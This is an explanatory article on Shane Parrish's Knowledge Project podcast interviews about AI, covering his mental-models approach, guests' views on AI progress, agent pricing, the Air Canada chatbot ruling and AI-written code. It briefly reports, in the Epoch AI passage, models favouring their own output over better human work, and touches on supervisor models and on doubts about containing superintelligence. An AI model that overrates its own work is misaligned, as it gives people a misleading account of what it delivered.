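# Shane Parrish's Knowledge Project interviews on AI and its risks

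## Shane Parrish, Farnam Street and the mental-models approach to AI

Shane Parrish is a Canadian writer and interviewer who runs Farnam Street, a website about making better decisions. Since 2015 he has hosted *The Knowledge Project*, a podcast of long conversations with founders, investors and researchers. AI came up occasionally in the podcast's early years and became a regular subject in 2025, when guests began to include people who build and sell the technology, among them the chairman and the president of OpenAI. Parrish is not an AI researcher, and most of the audience works in business.

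A few terms recur in these conversations. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using software and other tools, while a plain chatbot only replies. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run these models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed meaning, but on the show OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, defines it as a system that does any task a person can do at a computer, as well or better.

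### From signals intelligence to a website for investors

Parrish, a computer scientist from Halifax, Nova Scotia, went straight from college to the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals-intelligence agency, and started work there on 28 August 2001, two weeks before the September 11 attacks. Parrish was promoted quickly in the upheaval that followed and was managing a large staff at 24, according to *How an Intelligence Expert Helps Wall Street Mavens Think Smarter*, WRAL's reprint of a New York Times profile.

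The job involved decisions that Parrish felt unready to make. Parrish later told the podcaster Greg McKeown that they affected "my country and other countries and troops in theater". An MBA was little help. In an interview excerpted on Farnam Street, Parrish called the degree "all about vocabulary" and complained that it rewarded memorizing the names of things over understanding them.

Parrish found it helpful to read Charlie Munger, Warren Buffett's longtime partner at the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Munger argued that good judgment comes from knowing the big ideas of many disciplines. Parrish started an anonymous blog to work through this material and gave it the address 68131-1440, after Berkshire's postal code in Omaha, because he thought nobody would type in a string of digits. The blog's later name is also a tribute to Berkshire, whose offices are at 3555 Farnam Street.

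People found the blog anyway, and by about 2012, 80 percent of its followers worked on Wall Street, many of them fund managers still recovering from the financial crisis. Parrish left intelligence work in 2017 to run the site full time. By the time of the profile, the business included a newsletter with 190,000 subscribers, a members' forum at $250 a year, reading retreats in places like Hawaii and the Bahamas, and personal coaching in decision-making for some financiers. The same material went into the series *The Great Mental Models*, whose first volumes Parrish wrote with Rhiannon Beaubien, and the book *Clear Thinking* (2023).

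The newsletter, Brain Food, has since grown to nearly a million readers, by Farnam Street's own count. Paying members get podcast episodes early and without advertisements, along with hand-edited transcripts. In spring 2026, the directory PlayPodcasts listed *The Knowledge Project* under business, with 277 episodes totaling roughly 380 hours. Many recent episodes belong to a series called Outliers, in which Parrish tells the life story of a company founder, such as Ray Kroc of McDonald's.

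Advertising pays for part of the podcast, and some of the advertisers are AI companies. Granola, which makes an AI notepad for meetings, and HeyGen, which makes AI video software, both sponsored the 2026 episodes with Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Winston Weinberg of the legal AI company Harvey, according to the show notes on radio.dk's *The Knowledge Project*. The e-commerce company Shopify sponsored several episodes early in 2026, and its chief executive was a guest later that year. Some episodes also carry a notice that Parrish and the guests may own assets they discuss. There is no evidence that any of this changed what Parrish asked, but listeners may still want to know about it when judging a cheerful forecast.

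### Mental models

Parrish uses "mental model" to mean a simple, reusable account of how something works, borrowed from any discipline and used to make decisions. Compound interest and natural selection are examples. Munger's argument for collecting them is that problems cross the boundaries between university departments, so someone who knows only accounting will see every problem as an accounting problem. Farnam Street's main article on mental models explains about a hundred. Four of the general ones, all from the first volume of *The Great Mental Models*, give a fair idea of the rest.

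Inversion means working backwards from the result you want to avoid. A manager planning a product launch first asks what would guarantee failure, then removes those things one at a time. This is often easier than asking how to succeed, since disasters tend to have a few recognizable causes. Second-order thinking means following a consequence to its own consequences, and Parrish's shorthand for it is the question "And then what?" For example, a shop may win customers by cutting prices, but then its rivals cut theirs, the customers return to them, and every shop in town earns less than before.

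The other two are about the limits of knowledge. A circle of competence, Buffett's phrase, is the area in which a person has real experience. Its size matters less than knowing where it ends, because serious mistakes happen just outside the edge, where people still feel like experts. "The map is not the territory" is a line from the philosopher Alfred Korzybski. Every description of the world has to leave things out to be useful, and people get into trouble when they forget this, as when executives manage the figures on a dashboard and lose sight of the business they represent.

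How much mental models help is open to question. With a hundred to choose from, a clever person can nearly always find one that supports what they already wanted to do, and nothing in the list settles which model fits the case at hand. Parrish knows this. The full title of Tim Ferriss's interview with him, *Shane Parrish on Wisdom from Warren Buffett, Rules for Better Thinking* (2023), includes "The Dangers of Mental Models", and in it Parrish explained why learning the names of biases gives so little protection from them. People tell themselves a story about why the sunk-cost fallacy does not apply this time, and "the smarter you are, the better those stories get". The remark also applies well to founders forecasting the future of their own industry.

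Parrish's answer is to depend less on being right. Ferriss's website, tim.blog, quotes him as saying, "Ordinary moments determine your position, and your position determines your options." Parrish argued that Warren Buffett's intelligence wouldn't matter if he had only bad options, because "everybody looks like an idiot when they're in a bad position". Someone with savings and no debt doesn't need to know when the next recession will come, while someone who has borrowed heavily needs to predict it almost to the month, which they can't do.

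Applied to AI (an illustration, not Parrish's own application), this would mean spending less time predicting when AGI will arrive and more on what would leave a person or a company in reasonable shape whether it comes in two years or twenty. Parrish asks both sorts of question in his interviews. In one 2026 episode he asked a guest to predict the next 18 to 24 months, and a few minutes later asked which skills would be worth more in ten years. The second question is much closer to the method, though answering it still requires some forecasting.

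### What Parrish has said about AI

Parrish tends to give his own opinions on AI in asides. An early one came in the Ferriss interview, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, in a segment on why anyone should still write in the age of AI. Parrish argued that writing is how "we realize we don't understand what we're talking about". A half-formed idea feels complete until its owner tries to write it down and finds the gaps. The attempt also produces new ideas. If he is right, a person who has a language model write a memo misses these benefits. According to the show's summary in Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans took the same view on the podcast two years later and applied it to students who hand their homework to AI.

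By 2026 Parrish had noticed that even essays written without devices could resemble AI writing. The fullest public record of his thinking is Farnam Street's *Tobi Lütke*, the page for an interview with Shopify's chief executive, which includes a complete transcript with a warning that it may contain errors. Parrish told Lütke that his children write their school essays by hand, in class, with no devices in the room, and that the essays still "look like AI". Lütke had noticed adults doing it too, and admitted to using the term "load-bearing" more than before because the AI model Claude uses it often. These are anecdotes, and school essays were formulaic long before chatbots. But the anecdotes suggest an effect that a ban on devices would not prevent, since the children had evidently picked up the style somewhere else.

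Parrish was more positive about AI as an aid to decisions. He suggested to Lütke that its best use is "expanding your context window personally". A context window is the amount of text a language model can take into account at once, so the idea is that AI helps a person keep more of the relevant facts in view while deciding. Lütke agreed. For a really important decision, he has an agent set up five or six "experts". One looks at the data, another reads research papers, and others take the business or engineering side. Each role runs on models from several different companies. A model picked at random then combines the answers, and the best model available reads everything and writes the conclusion. Lütke said this costs 15 to 20 dollars and takes half an hour, while a person would need a month to do the same work. He still makes the decision himself because he thinks a machine cannot take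 responsibility for one.

This is close to a software version of Munger's program. Lütke said that one of the things he most likes to get from AI is relevant starting points from other disciplines, including answers that Greek philosophers reached long ago and that a company would otherwise reinvent badly. The weakness of this approach is that five roles played by one language model may share most of their blind spots, whereas five human experts with different careers have different ones. Using models from several companies should help, but it is unclear how much, because they learn from much of the same text.

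In the same conversation, Lütke argued that as AI improves, taste and judgment will be the most valuable human skills, and that intuition is judgment made instantaneous by practice. Parrish objected, borrowing a model from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that "for intuition you need a lot of reps, same environment, and rapid feedback". In a stable environment, the same signs tend to come before the same results. Repetition gives a person enough cases to learn the pattern, and quick feedback shows which guesses were wrong while the person still remembers making them. Firefighters and chess players have all three conditions. Parrish said the conditions "don't exist" here, presumably meaning in the kind of strategic decisions a chief executive faces.

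Lütke replied that feedback is necessary for success but not for intuition, and that intuition is worth most where feedback is missing. If a company has five good paths and one of them produces a visible result this quarter, everyone will take that one, so the neglected value lies along the other four. Parrish said he had never heard anyone make this argument. It is interesting, and compatible with Kahneman's, because Kahneman's conditions are about when a gut feeling deserves trust, while Lütke was describing situations in which a gut feeling may be all there is. Lütke also conceded that some feedback has to arrive eventually. His later example of intuition, a chess professional who looks at a single move because it seems beautiful, comes from a game with fixed rules and a clear result every time, the kind of setting Kahneman had in mind.

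So Parrish's objection still holds, and it complicates the view, shared by several guests, that human judgment gains value as machines take over routine work. Work with fast, checkable results is the easiest to automate. If people are left with the slow, ambiguous decisions, those are the ones where, on Kahneman's account, their intuition has had the least chance to improve.

Parrish sounded openly doubtful that people could contain superintelligence. He told Lütke that it is by definition smarter than people, and asked how we can "have the hubris to think that we can contain it". When Lütke responded by criticizing people who warn about AI, Parrish asked again. His doubt does not mean he accepted the most dramatic forecasts. In *The Right Time to Read*, the issue of Farnam Street's Brain Food from 14 September 2025, he recommended the Evans episode as a challenge to "the AI hype machine",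 though a notice for an episode is better evidence of Evans's position than of Parrish's.

### The AI episodes

The table lists the main AI episodes up to the summer of 2026. The dates for March to May 2026 come from Radoxo's episode list, *The Knowledge Project*. The Lütke interview is harder to date exactly, but Summify, a site that summarizes videos, had listed it by 21 August 2026.

| Date | Guest | Who the guest is |
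|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chris Dixon | Investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |
| By early 2021 (members only) | Melanie Mitchell | Computer scientist who studies AI and analogy at the Santa Fe Institute |
| Early 2025 (no. 217) | Josh Wolfe | Co-founder of Lux Capital, which invests in science and technology companies |
| April 2025 (no. 224) | Bret Taylor | Chairman of OpenAI and co-founder of Sierra, which sells customer-service agents |
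| September 2025 | Benedict Evans | Technology analyst and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz |
| 31 March 2026 | Joe Liemandt | Founder of Trilogy Software and principal of Alpha School, where AI delivers the academic lessons |
| 22 April 2026 | Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president of OpenAI |
| 12 May 2026 | Winston Weinberg | Co-founder and chief executive of Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers |
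| By August 2026 | Tobi Lütke | Founder and chief executive of Shopify |

Several other interviews from early 2026 touch on AI. Nicolai Tangen, who manages Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund, discussed whether there is an AI bubble and whether machines will replace human investors. Vlad Tenev of the trading app Robinhood described three phases in which companies adopt AI. Connor Teskey, the head of Brookfield Asset Management, talked about data centers, in which Brookfield invests.

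Most of the guests in the table make AI products, invest in companies that do, or run businesses that depend on using them. Mitchell, an academic, is the clearest exception, and Evans makes a living from analysis. None of the guests works mainly on AI safety. People in the industry know things outsiders don't, particularly about how their own customers and engineers use the technology, but they also have a financial stake in the answers to questions like how many jobs will disappear or how strictly governments should regulate AI.

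Farnam Street usually reserves full transcripts for members. Its free episode pages instead list "Key Ideas" or "Tiny Lessons", some of which are the guest's own words in quotation marks. The rest are the show's paraphrases, which can be blunter than what the guest said and leave out hesitations and qualifications.

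## How far and how fast AI will go

The guests who discussed AI's progress mostly argued about the obstacles to it. Melanie Mitchell thought the obstacle was AI's lack of common sense, and she doubted that more data would fix this. Greg Brockman and Bret Taylor of OpenAI expected engineers to keep overcoming obstacles, given enough compute. Josh Wolfe, an investor, pointed to obstacles outside the AI itself, namely slow websites and slow biology.

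### Common sense

Mitchell's episode came out well before ChatGPT and accompanied her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). In the excerpts on Farnam Street's *Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell compared a self-driving car with a teenager learning to drive. Engineers train the car on "millions of hours of video" with everything in it labeled. The teenager can learn by driving with a parent because a sixteen-year-old already knows a great deal about how the world behaves. For example, a driver will go straight over a little pile of snow but steer around a pile of broken glass. Driving instructors don't need to teach this because their students already know what snow and glass are like, knowledge that Mitchell said "machines don't have".

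This matters because a car will keep meeting rare situations. Each is unlikely, but there are a great many kinds, and a system that has learned only from examples may have no example to go by. The book calls this the long tail. It also warns that a high score can hide the problem. One of Mitchell's graduate students trained a neural network to tell photographs with animals from those without. The network did well, but the student found that it was relying on blurred backgrounds, which are common in animal pictures because photographers focus on the animal. Mitchell thinks people avoid many such mistakes because they start from knowledge that infants acquire early (objects still exist when out of sight, other people have goals) and extend it by analogy. The book said that machines with anything similar were a long way off.

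The easiest version of this argument no longer held once ChatGPT appeared. A language model can explain why nobody should drive over broken glass, because plenty of people have written about broken glass. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Mitchell and David Krakauer wrote that researchers were divided over whether such models understand language in any humanlike sense, and called for a science that could deal with several kinds of understanding.

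A harder test uses problems that nobody has written about. In the ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles draw only on basic ideas like objects, counting and symmetry, so memorized text helps little. Nobody had beaten the benchmark when Mike Knoop co-founded the ARC Prize in 2024, and he argued in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI* that scale alone would not be enough.

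The scores then rose very quickly. On the second version of the test, Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) reported 3 percent for OpenAI's o3 model. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent. The third version consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, humans could solve all of it and the best models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later ARC Prize verified a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent.

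If the common-sense argument was a forecast that machines would stay bad at unfamiliar problems, it failed, at least for problems presented on a screen. Knoop's narrower point held up better, because the gains came from new training methods as well as from size. Mitchell has since studied how models get their answers. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state the rule behind ARC-type puzzles. Some models matched human accuracy, but their stated rules relied on surface features more often than people's did, which is the same problem as the blurred backgrounds. Those were 2025 models, though, and a perfect score on unfamiliar games is harder to explain by shortcuts than a good score on photographs.

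### The bet on simple methods

The new models surprised Bret Taylor, a computer scientist by training who had stopped following language models after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which nearly all of them now rest. Then he saw a chair in the shape of an avocado, drawn by OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. "I had no idea computers could do that," he said, according to the transcript opening on Farnam Street's *Bret Taylor*. He placed this in the summer of 2022 but warned that he might be off by a year, and OpenAI had in fact first shown the avocado chairs in January 2021. ChatGPT surprised him again, and he admitted that the chair had not led him to foresee what came next. Such surprises are evidence that someone's expectations were too low, but they are little help in judging how far to raise them.

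Brockman had been expecting something like this for longer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he traced the idea to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Turing thought writing rules for answering every question would be too hard, so he proposed a "child machine" that a teacher could train with rewards and punishments. This struck Brockman, a programmer, because programmers normally have to understand a solution before they can write it.

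OpenAI's plan came from an offsite in Napa, California, where Brockman gathered the researchers he hoped to recruit in 2015. According to Summify's *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*, a machine-made summary of the episode, the plan had three steps: solve reinforcement learning, solve unsupervised learning, then gradually learn more complicated things. Reinforcement learning is Turing's method, in which a program tries things and gets a reward when they work. In unsupervised learning, a program finds patterns in data that nobody has labeled. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman* says OpenAI has followed this plan for a decade. That is loosely true, partly because the third step could cover almost anything. In practice, the order of the first two steps changed. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI first trains a new base model on a huge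 amount of data, then uses reinforcement learning to have it practice solving problems.

In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Brockman explained the appeal of text prediction as a route to intelligence. OpenAI had trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and "somehow it learned a state of the art sentiment analysis classifier". It could tell whether a review was favorable, although nobody had asked it to. Happy and angry customers write different next sentences, so a model that detects the mood will predict better. Similarly, the most reliable way to predict the last line of a worked physics problem is to work out the physics. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the point is "understanding the underlying process" that produced the data.

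The argument shows that reasoning would help a model predict, but training might not produce it, because training rewards anything that improves the guesses, including shortcuts like the one Mitchell's student found. This is one reason the reinforcement step matters so much. In that step, the model gets no reward for a plausible guess at the last line if the answer is wrong.

OpenAI tested the other half of the plan on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight on a map they can only partly see. Its programs learned by playing against copies of themselves, using a fairly simple algorithm and a lot of computing power. In April 2019 they beat the reigning world champions. According to Summify, Brockman concluded that simple methods could rival human intuition at a large enough scale. The network was about as big as an insect's brain, and he wondered what one the size of a human brain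 would do.

The result was impressive, but it does not really answer Mitchell. By OpenAI's count, the system needed about 45,000 years of play, and it played a cut-down version of Dota with 17 of more than 100 characters. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. The result did show that OpenAI could make up for this inefficiency if it could afford enough computers.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had estimated how much compute AGI would take, and they thought it would cost more than a nonprofit could raise. Investors will put in far more than donors if they can expect a return. According to Summify's summary, Brockman recalled that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever all agreed on the need for a for-profit company, which OpenAI set up in 2019. Musk later sued over the change, so this is one side's account of a dispute. The founders were right at least about the cost. Brockman told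 Stratechery that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI computing. In the interview with Kantrowitz, he said OpenAI still lacked the compute for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

### Data, compute and algorithms

Parrish asked Taylor what was holding AI back, suggesting regulation, compute, energy, data and the models themselves. Taylor reduced the list to data, compute and algorithms, and argued that although each runs into limits, progress in another usually relieves them. His own words are in Coconote's *Insights on AI Development and Leadership*, an automatic transcript with some errors.

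Developers may have used up most of the good text data. They can make more data by having models write new text or by running simulations, which Taylor considered better because simulations have to obey rules. For example, a simulated road for training self-driving cars never turns into a loop-the-loop, because physics doesn't allow it. Compute is expensive, and a new model loses its value quickly when a better one appears. But reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out intermediate steps before answering, showed that developers could get better answers by using more compute on each question instead of training ever larger models. This advance in algorithms helped with both data and compute. Taylor thought it very unlikely that progress in all three would stall at the same time, though he said he wasn't an expert in any of them.

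This reasoning has a gap, because the three inputs work together and a hard enough limit on one could hold up progress even if the other two were fine. Taylor's evidence is that somebody has so far always found a way around such limits, and events since the interview support him. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, similarly expected reasoning to drive progress in 2025 while the returns from larger training runs diminished. Memory is another example. Brockman told Stratechery that two years earlier people in the field would have said models needed very long context windows, but letting a model write notes to itself turned out to work "unreasonably" well.

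Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doesn't accept that models can supply their own data. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls synthetic data "a big mistake". He argues that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a mind has to keep correcting itself against the real world. He estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. His criticism is awkward for OpenAI because his essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known defense of the view that simple methods with more compute beat clever ones.

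Taylor said he was optimistic that reasoning models were "generating net new ideas", and he was right about this. Two mathematical results from late 2026 were new, so no model could have copied them from its training text. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

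Taylor's argument should also work best in mathematics. A proof checker can reject every wrong attempt, so a model can practice on problems it makes up without training on its own wrong proofs. Sutton's objection has little force there, since mathematics has no outside world for the simulator to get wrong. It has more force in medicine or business strategy, which have no equivalent of Lean to check the answers.

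### Who builds the models, and who owns the data

Few companies can take part if compute costs this much. Taylor compared language models with servers, which most companies now rent from a few cloud providers instead of building their own. He expected the same to happen with what he called foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which others build products. He considered frontier models, the one or two most advanced at any time, a different business because the value of reaching AGI would justify almost any expense. He saw no good reason to pay for the fourth-best model when customers could use the best one or a free one. He said start-ups that tried to build models had "the cost structure of a pharmaceutical company but not the business model".

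Wolfe went further, according to the show's summary on Farnam Street's *Josh Wolfe*. He expects even the leading models to become commodities, products so alike that buyers choose on price. The lasting value would be in "the repository of data" that only one company has, such as Bloomberg's financial data, hospital records and drug companies' failed experiments, which rarely get published. He admired Meta for giving away its Llama models while keeping the data from WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook to itself.

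The evidence on whether AI models are commodities is mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI compared six recent models on tasks from its own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, as Wolfe would expect, but Claude scored 17 points higher on the actual tasks. Customers who try both on real work might therefore not find them interchangeable.

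Wolfe's claim about data is harder to check. McGrew disagrees and argues in *OpenAI’s former Head of Research, Bob McGrew* that private data will lose value too. The answer probably depends on how hard it would be to get the same information again. A cheap AI agent that can run nonstop could redo much of a market-research report, but it would have to wait for patients' outcomes to recreate twenty years of patient records or a failed drug trial.

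### The speed of the web and the speed of biology

When Parrish asked Wolfe about his current obsessions, Wolfe was most interested in waiting. In the opening of the transcript on Farnam Street's *Josh Wolfe*, he said that evolution found enzymes that speed up chemical reactions, "but you can't move faster than the speed of biology". He saw a similar limit in ChatGPT Operator, an early OpenAI agent that clicked through websites for its user, so it could go no faster than the pages loaded.

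Of the two limits, the one on the web is much easier to get around. One agent may have to wait for a page, but a company can run a thousand agents at once, and website owners can rebuild their sites to suit them. Wolfe himself expected new businesses to form for this purpose. He also thought that agents would use ordinary websites as people do, which would make APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another, less important. Brockman's description of Astra fits that forecast. He told Stratechery that for two years engineers had to write a separate connector for each piece of software they wanted an AI to use. He called a model that can work with a screen, keyboard and mouse "almost this universal connector".

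Progress in biology is harder to speed up. Taylor gave the example of the pharmaceutical industry, where, as he understood it, clinical trials are a main bottleneck. An AI that discovered new therapies might therefore not change the pace very much, however intelligent it was. Researchers would still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. Testing whether a drug helps people live five years longer takes at least five years.

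Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist and physicist, doubted that a computer could simulate the patients instead, in his *Future of Science Technology QA July 18 2025 Transcript* (2025). He said simulations give some information, but biology is full of computational irreducibility, his term for processes with no shortcut, where "you just have to run it and see what happens". His claim applies to any level of intelligence, because a cleverer observer still has to run the process.

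Taylor's example is a little too pessimistic. Most drugs that enter trials fail, and an AI that chose better candidates would produce more successful drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took as long as before. Wolfe was hopeful about the earlier stages of research as well. He imagined scientists thinking up hypotheses on a beach while AI searched the literature and robotic laboratories ran the experiments day and night. He worried that such laboratories might be too orderly, since penicillin and Viagra both came from accidents, and that engineers would have to build in some randomness.

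The mathematical results of 2026 fit this picture. Taylor had said that a system might find new insights in mathematics, which would be "delightful and amazing", without being equally useful everywhere. Progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon AI will cure diseases, because most of what makes medicine slow, such as the need to test treatments on patients, doesn't apply to proofs.

### What would count as AGI

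Taylor had this unevenness in mind when he limited his definition of AGI to "any task that a person can do at a computer". An AI can act directly on anything with a digital interface, he reasoned, but what happens away from a computer often depends on things other than intelligence. He mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen, who asks which parts of the economy could quickly absorb more intelligence. Taylor also wanted the system to generalize to fields it wasn't specifically trained in. He called the definition reasonable but imprecise.

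Brockman has used nearly the same boundary. He told Kantrowitz, in an interview that StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* also transcribes, that it was "extremely clear" AGI would arrive within a couple of years. He said it would still be "jagged", much better at some things than others, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer. He told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, and that it "hasn't played out like that at all".

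Epoch AI's study is a good test of Taylor's version because its staff do nearly all their work at computers. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent when people graded its work against that standard. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

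By Taylor's definition, AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026. "Any task" is strict, so one research group's ordinary work is enough to show that the models don't meet it. Brockman's "almost any" is easier to satisfy but harder to test, since he didn't say how many failures it allows. By Turing's test, AGI would already have arrived, because language models reached the point some time ago where people can't tell their conversation from a person's. Someone who tells Parrish that AGI is two years away could mean any of these, and the difference matters a great deal to a business deciding whom to hire.

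## AI agents and the future of work

Bret Taylor's company, Sierra, already sells AI agents as a substitute for one kind of office work. They answer phone calls and chats for companies such as the health insurer Cigna and the radio broadcaster SiriusXM. Taylor's forecasts about customer service are therefore partly a sales pitch, though he also sees more of these agents in use than most people do.

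### From menus to conversations

A company's website limits customers to the tasks the company has chosen to include. Anyone with a different problem has to guess which page comes closest, or phone and wait. An agent lets customers describe the problem in their own words, however many parts it has. For example, no menu has an option for a gift that was sent to an old address and is needed for a party on Saturday, but a customer could explain all of this to an agent. Taylor said on Farnam Street that with an AI agent "the agency goes to the customer".

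This applies less to the answer than to the question, because the company still decides what the agent may look up and what it may grant. In early 2026, Taylor explained how this works at Sierra on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe. Sierra's clients give an agent goals and limits, and the agent works out the steps itself. Other models, which Taylor calls supervisors, check its reasoning. If the agent is about to answer from memory when it should have looked up the policy, a supervisor sends the decision back with notes. Famous brands need these checks most, because a language model's training data contains so much about them, and so little about obscure companies, that the model is more likely to answer questions about famous brands without looking anything up.

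Taylor, who sells AI agents, said a phone call that costs $10 or $20 with a person could cost 10 or 20 cents with an AI agent, and that his clients' agents resolve between 70 and 90 percent of cases. These figures are his own and come from clients who chose to buy the agents.

### Paying for results

Business software vendors usually charge an annual fee for each user, or "seat". This model is awkward for selling AI agents, because an agent that does its job well reduces the number of seats the client needs. Sierra instead charges a pre-agreed rate for each case its agent resolves. According to Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, a prevented cancellation or an extra sale also counts as an outcome, and in most cases the client pays nothing if the agent has to pass the customer to a person. Sierra's competitor Intercom bills clients of its Fin agent only for resolved issues, according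 to Stripe, which handles the billing.

Taylor distinguished charging per resolved case from charging by usage. A seller who charges for the text an agent processes earns more when the agent produces unnecessary text, but one who charges per resolved case has to pay for it. He compared the change to online advertising, where advertisers went from paying per view to paying per click.

The pricing model suits fewer jobs than the pitch suggests. Eighteen months after introducing it, Sierra conceded in *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) that it is more complicated to run than the alternatives and "only works where the software is highly autonomous and highly attributable". If a subscriber calls to cancel, talks to an agent and stays, it can be unclear whether the agent saved the account or the subscriber only wanted to complain. For work like routing calls, Sierra may charge per conversation instead.

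Much also depends on how "resolved" is defined. A customer who gives up can look much like a satisfied one, and a seller paid per resolution has a reason to count both. Clients can guard against this by agreeing on the criteria in advance, as Sierra's clients do, but wrong answers that customers believe are harder to catch.

### The Air Canada case

Taylor cited an Air Canada case to Parrish as a warning. According to Farnam Street's summary, an AI hallucinated a bereavement policy that the airline was then legally required to honor. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gives a slightly different account.

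Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already traveled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. In February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

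Before the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of a company's website like any other page, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers have no duty to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The decision contains two $10 slips in addition, both in the airline's favor. The damages should have been $670.88.)

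Rivers awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing an invented policy. Negligent misrepresentation is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. A company that could show it had taken proper care might win. Air Canada also said that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so a company that produced its terms might do better. Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of existing law on automated tools.

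It is also unclear whether the chatbot hallucinated anything. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was, and the conversation took place nearly three weeks before ChatGPT was released. Taylor described earlier chatbots as "multiple choice machines or something". Air Canada's chatbot may have been repeating an incorrect sentence written by someone at the airline.

Taylor's warning still holds after these corrections, because the company had to pay for the mistake whatever caused it. But an error in a script is the same every time, so someone can fix it once. A language model can make a different mistake with each customer, which makes it harder to prove reasonable care. Moffatt's conversation would probably have counted as a success in a simple tally of resolved conversations, since the customer got a clear answer and bought two tickets.

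### Who writes the code

Taylor expected even larger changes in his own trade. He told Parrish in April 2025 that people had designed most programming languages "to make it easy for the author of code to type it quickly". Python, for example, is short and readable, but many mistakes only show up when the program runs. Rust makes programmers spell out much more, which lets its compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, reject whole classes of errors in advance. An AI can supply this extra detail, which is tedious for people to write, with almost no effort.

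Taylor wanted to go further and use languages built for formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program meets its specification. Engineers would operate code-generating machines, and their main job would be to make sure the code was right. In Farnam Street's paraphrase, he predicted that most current practice would be obsolete within two years, and that employees hired for today's problems would become productive just as their skills went out of date.

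The best evidence for this so far is a rewrite of Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code from the Zig language to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone can read, so a supervisor has to rely on the compiler and tests. The project closely fits Taylor's forecast, including the choice of language.

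Bun was a favorable case, though, because its old version already defined what the new one should do. Most software projects start with a vague request from someone who hasn't thought through the details. Formal verification doesn't remove this problem, since a proof only shows that a program matches its specification. A chatbot proven to repeat Air Canada's approved text exactly would still have given Moffatt the same bad advice if that text was wrong.

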